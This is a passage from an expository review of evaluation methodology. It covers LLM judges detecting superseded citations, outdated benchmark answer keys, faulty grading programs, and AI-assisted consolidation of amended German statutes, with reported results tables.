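| Decoy | Cites a different RFC that a newer one updates but does not replace | One that objects whenever a newer document exists |

The fault resembles telling Anna that she has 30 days, and the date control resembles telling Ben the same.

In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, caught 42 of 48 faults, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was flagging nearly every old citation. Without the date controls, its catch rate would have made it look like a good judge. With two worked examples in the prompt, it flagged only five date controls.

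The judge also has to give a reason, and a fault counts as caught only if the reason is that a later document replaced the cited one. The reason matters most for correct answers, which served as controls. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 controls, but none of its objections was that the document was out of date. Counting every objection would have made it look far worse at checking dates than it was.

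### A complete record and one with gaps

In the basic setting, the judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without the sentences that mention the replacement. In another setting, the prompt also included a line from the index giving the cited document's status on the date in question.

| Judge | Faults caught (of 48): texts only, with record | Decoys wrongly flagged (of 48): texts only, with record |
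|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46, 48 | 8, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43, 48 | 6, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 48 | 9, 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31, 47 | 6, 0 |

The record helped every judge catch more faults and flag fewer decoys. But a program that looked up each cited document in the index would catch all 48 faults and flag no decoys, so a judge with a complete record adds nothing to this check.

Real records have gaps, so Shah and colleagues deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from their record. For those 24, the added line listed the old document as in force, although the judge could still read both texts. They also tried three other ways of presenting the same incomplete record. The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught.

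| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labeled an unverified note | With a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and passed most of the missed faults without comment. With this record, Gemini caught 25 of the 48 faults, so a team using Gemini this way to count stale citations would have found about half of them.

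The judges' behavior is partly defensible, since the prompt called the line an "amendment record lookup" and didn't indicate that anything was missing. But "no replacement recorded" is a true statement about an incomplete record, and it led to almost as many misses as "in force".

With a warning, three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, but their false alarms returned too. GPT-5.5 flagged eight decoys and Gemini six, as many as with the texts alone. The researchers conclude that these judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two case by case. The decoy results fit that conclusion, because the record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed both would have had no reason to flag more of them.

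The drop recurred when the researchers deleted a different but overlapping half of the record. Differences between judges are less certain. In the pilot, where the record had different gaps, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught from the texts.

Judges given only the texts may also do worse on laws or contracts than they did on RFCs. Every judge caught at least 29 of the 33 replacements in which the two RFCs had nearly the same title, but of the 15 in which the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. Every decoy that a judge flagged also had a title similar to the newer document's. The judges seem to treat resemblance as a sign of replacement, which works for RFCs but could fail for a contract amendment that looks nothing like the contract.

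### Answer keys that age

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined the answer keys of five popular tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out questions whose factual answers can change over time. They then searched the web on 18 and 19 July 2025 for the current answers and compared them with the answer keys and with the answers of eight models. One key still listed China as the most populous country, though India has overtaken it.

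| Benchmark (year) | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated keys among them | Current answers marked wrong, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2% | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 14% | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10% | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 20% | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11% | 28% | 11–22% |

The last column gives what the paper calls the evaluation misleading rate:

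misleading rate = current answers that the key marks wrong ÷ all time-sensitive questions

Suppose a test has 100 time-sensitive questions, 30 of them with outdated keys. A model that answers every question with current facts scores only 70, because 30 of its correct answers are marked wrong, a misleading rate of 30%. A model whose answers all match the facts at the time the test appeared scores 100, although only 70 of those answers are still true. The test therefore ranks the outdated model above the current one. Counting every mismatch with the key as a stale answer would also attribute 30 stale answers to the current model and none to the outdated one.

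Outdated answer keys lower scores less on a general benchmark than on one made up entirely of changed rules, because most general questions don't depend on the date. If the 100 questions were part of a test of 1,000, the current model would lose three points out of 100. By the same arithmetic, outdated keys lower GPT-4o mini's score by between 0.4 points on TriviaQA and 4.5 on TruthfulQA.

The 64% for BoolQ is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. GPT-4o mini's answers matched the current answer on 78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and the key on 73%, so they must have matched both on at least 51%. The key was still current for those questions, so at most 49% could be outdated. The 64% and the 24% for Natural Questions are also identical, to two decimal places, to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on the same two benchmarks, so they may be copying errors. The other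 three figures, 28% to 37%, don't have this problem, but they may also be somewhat high, because about one in ten of the web answers failed a human check, and a wrong web answer can make a current key look outdated.

BoolQ also comes with a passage for each question, and the passages have aged too. GPT-4o mini agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the key when it answered without the passages, but when it was given them, it agreed with the key more often than with current facts, by 15 percentage points. A model should follow the passage in a reading test, but using the same questions to measure whether a model is up to date rewards it for adopting old facts.

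### Medical keys that fell behind

An old answer key can also make a successful update look like a failure. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on current US cancer guidelines and also tested it on MedGUIDE, an older benchmark whose lung cancer key they describe as largely outdated.

| Questions | Before the update | After fine-tuning (four formats) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, older key | 33% | 23–29% |
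| Lung cancer staging, current key | 45% | 53–58% |
| Liver cancer, guideline unchanged | 63% | 66–82% |

The liver cancer questions also come from MedGUIDE, and the model's gains on them make it unlikely that the training simply damaged it. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% and 85% on the lung cancer questions when graded with the older key. Either they also gave the old recommendations, or less of the key is outdated than the researchers think.

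In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) found that the answer key for his benchmark of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules no longer matched the guideline on acute rheumatic fever. On 23 October 2026 he corrected the key and regraded the models' stored answers without running the models again. He could not regrade answers the models gave with the rule's text in the prompt, presumably because that text was the old version, so he left them unscored.

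Each of Epstein's questions is stored with the source's web address, the date he read it, the sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. A program fetches the page again and checks that the sentence is still there. This check would catch an edited page, but it could miss a new edition at another address if the old page stayed online. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the keys, and nobody has independently reviewed them yet.

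### Following the policy and failing the test

A key can also contradict the written rule from the start. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks in which a model applies a written policy to a case. In one, RuleArena Tax, the model calculates the tax a person owes or gets back. Under the form's instructions, taxpayers subtract their credits from their tax and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the key did not change negative results to zero.

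In one case the tax was $7,102 and the credits were $8,192. When credits exceed the tax, the form requires entering zero for the difference, so after other taxes and payments the person owes $703. The answer key used −$1,090 instead, which gave a refund of $387. A model that followed the form was marked wrong. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key.

LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, had a correct key for its tax questions but a faulty grading program. It deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also could not accept any answer when the correct tax was zero. Xiao and Cai corrected both benchmarks and regraded the same responses:

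| Model | RuleArena Tax: accepted of 300 | LegalBench tax amounts: accepted of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 209 → 224 | 8 → 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 → 261 | 9 → 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 → 220 | 8 → 88 |

Wrong answers can also pass. In TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, an agent has to tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The grading program checks only the totals. The auditors submitted replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusions about the budget, and these received full marks.

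None of these faults comes from a rule change, but the audit also describes one that does. SOP-Bench, which the audit covered in addition to the nine, includes 200 cases of suspected abuse of a referral program. The original policy told the agent to choose the category with the most points. One account had four points for "no violation" and three for misleading advertising, so the correct decision under the policy was no action, but the answer key listed account closure. After a user reported such conflicts, the maintainers amended the policy to give priority to violations that require closure and did not change the key. All 200 answers now match the policy. An agent that correctly followed the original policy would still be marked wrong in that case, so anyone comparing old and new results needs to know which version of the policy each agent received.

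The auditors deliberately chose the benchmarks and many of the cases, so the examples show how grading can fail but not how often it does. Language models helped with the review, and no legal or tax expert took part.

### Keeping the statutes up to date

An answer key for legal questions is only as current as the statute text it is based on, and consolidated German texts can lag far behind the law. One data protection act took effect on 14 May 2024, but the free government website still had not incorporated it by 30 July 2025.

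Courts can also miss a rule change. In October 2019 an administrative court barred evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium. The court relied on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier, and the new limits allowed five more decibels.

Prior and colleagues describe both cases in their 2025 paper on automatic consolidation. They compared daily copies of the government website from 2019 to 2025 to find every change to four codes, and matched the changes to 140 issues of the federal law gazette. GPT-4.1 extracted the dates and the amending instructions from the gazette's PDF files. For example, an instruction might replace "3,000" with "5,000" in a given section. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, then wrote the new section from the old section and the instruction.

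| Code | Single amendments: exact match | Chains of amendments: exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 76% of 162 | 29% of 28 |
| Civil Code | 59% of 177 | 56% of 9 |
| Commercial Code | 53% of 254 | 27% of 37 |
| Income Tax Act | 30% of 315 | 2% of 43 |
| All four | 50% of 908 | 21% of 117 |

In a chain, a later amendment may depend on an earlier one. In the paper's example, the first amendment inserts a sentence about damage above 10,000 euros, and the next adds words to that sentence. If the model gets the insertion wrong, it may have no sentence to add the later words to. But the rate for chains could be lower even if chains were not especially hard. The average chain had 2.79 amendments, and if each had an independent 50% chance of coming out exactly right, only about 15% of chains would.

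A legal expert reviewed 100 of the texts that did not match exactly. About half of the differences were cosmetic or had little effect, but 36 materially changed the section's content and another 12 affected people's rights or something equally serious. If that sample is typical of single amendments, about a quarter of all the new texts would have misstated the law in a way that matters. Most of the errors would have been quick to correct once found.

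Some of the mismatches are probably not the model's fault. Extracting text from the PDFs introduced errors, which the researchers blame in particular for the poor results on the Income Tax Act. The answer key was the website's copies of the statutes, which are updated with delays. The researchers also had to leave out five gazette issues with retroactive amendments because the website doesn't backdate its texts. They recommend treating any automatically consolidated statute as a draft for a person to check.

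Shah and colleagues had similar trouble when they first tried their test on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, which also lack a consolidated version. An AI pipeline extracted a record of 186 changes from the documents. Two of the researchers checked 34 of them and found that five were not changes. The human reviewers also disagreed with the answer key, which was built with AI too, on 18 of 60 cases. The researchers dropped those cases and based none of their main findings on the Indian data. They corrected every entry their test relied on, but could not measure how many changes the record had missed.
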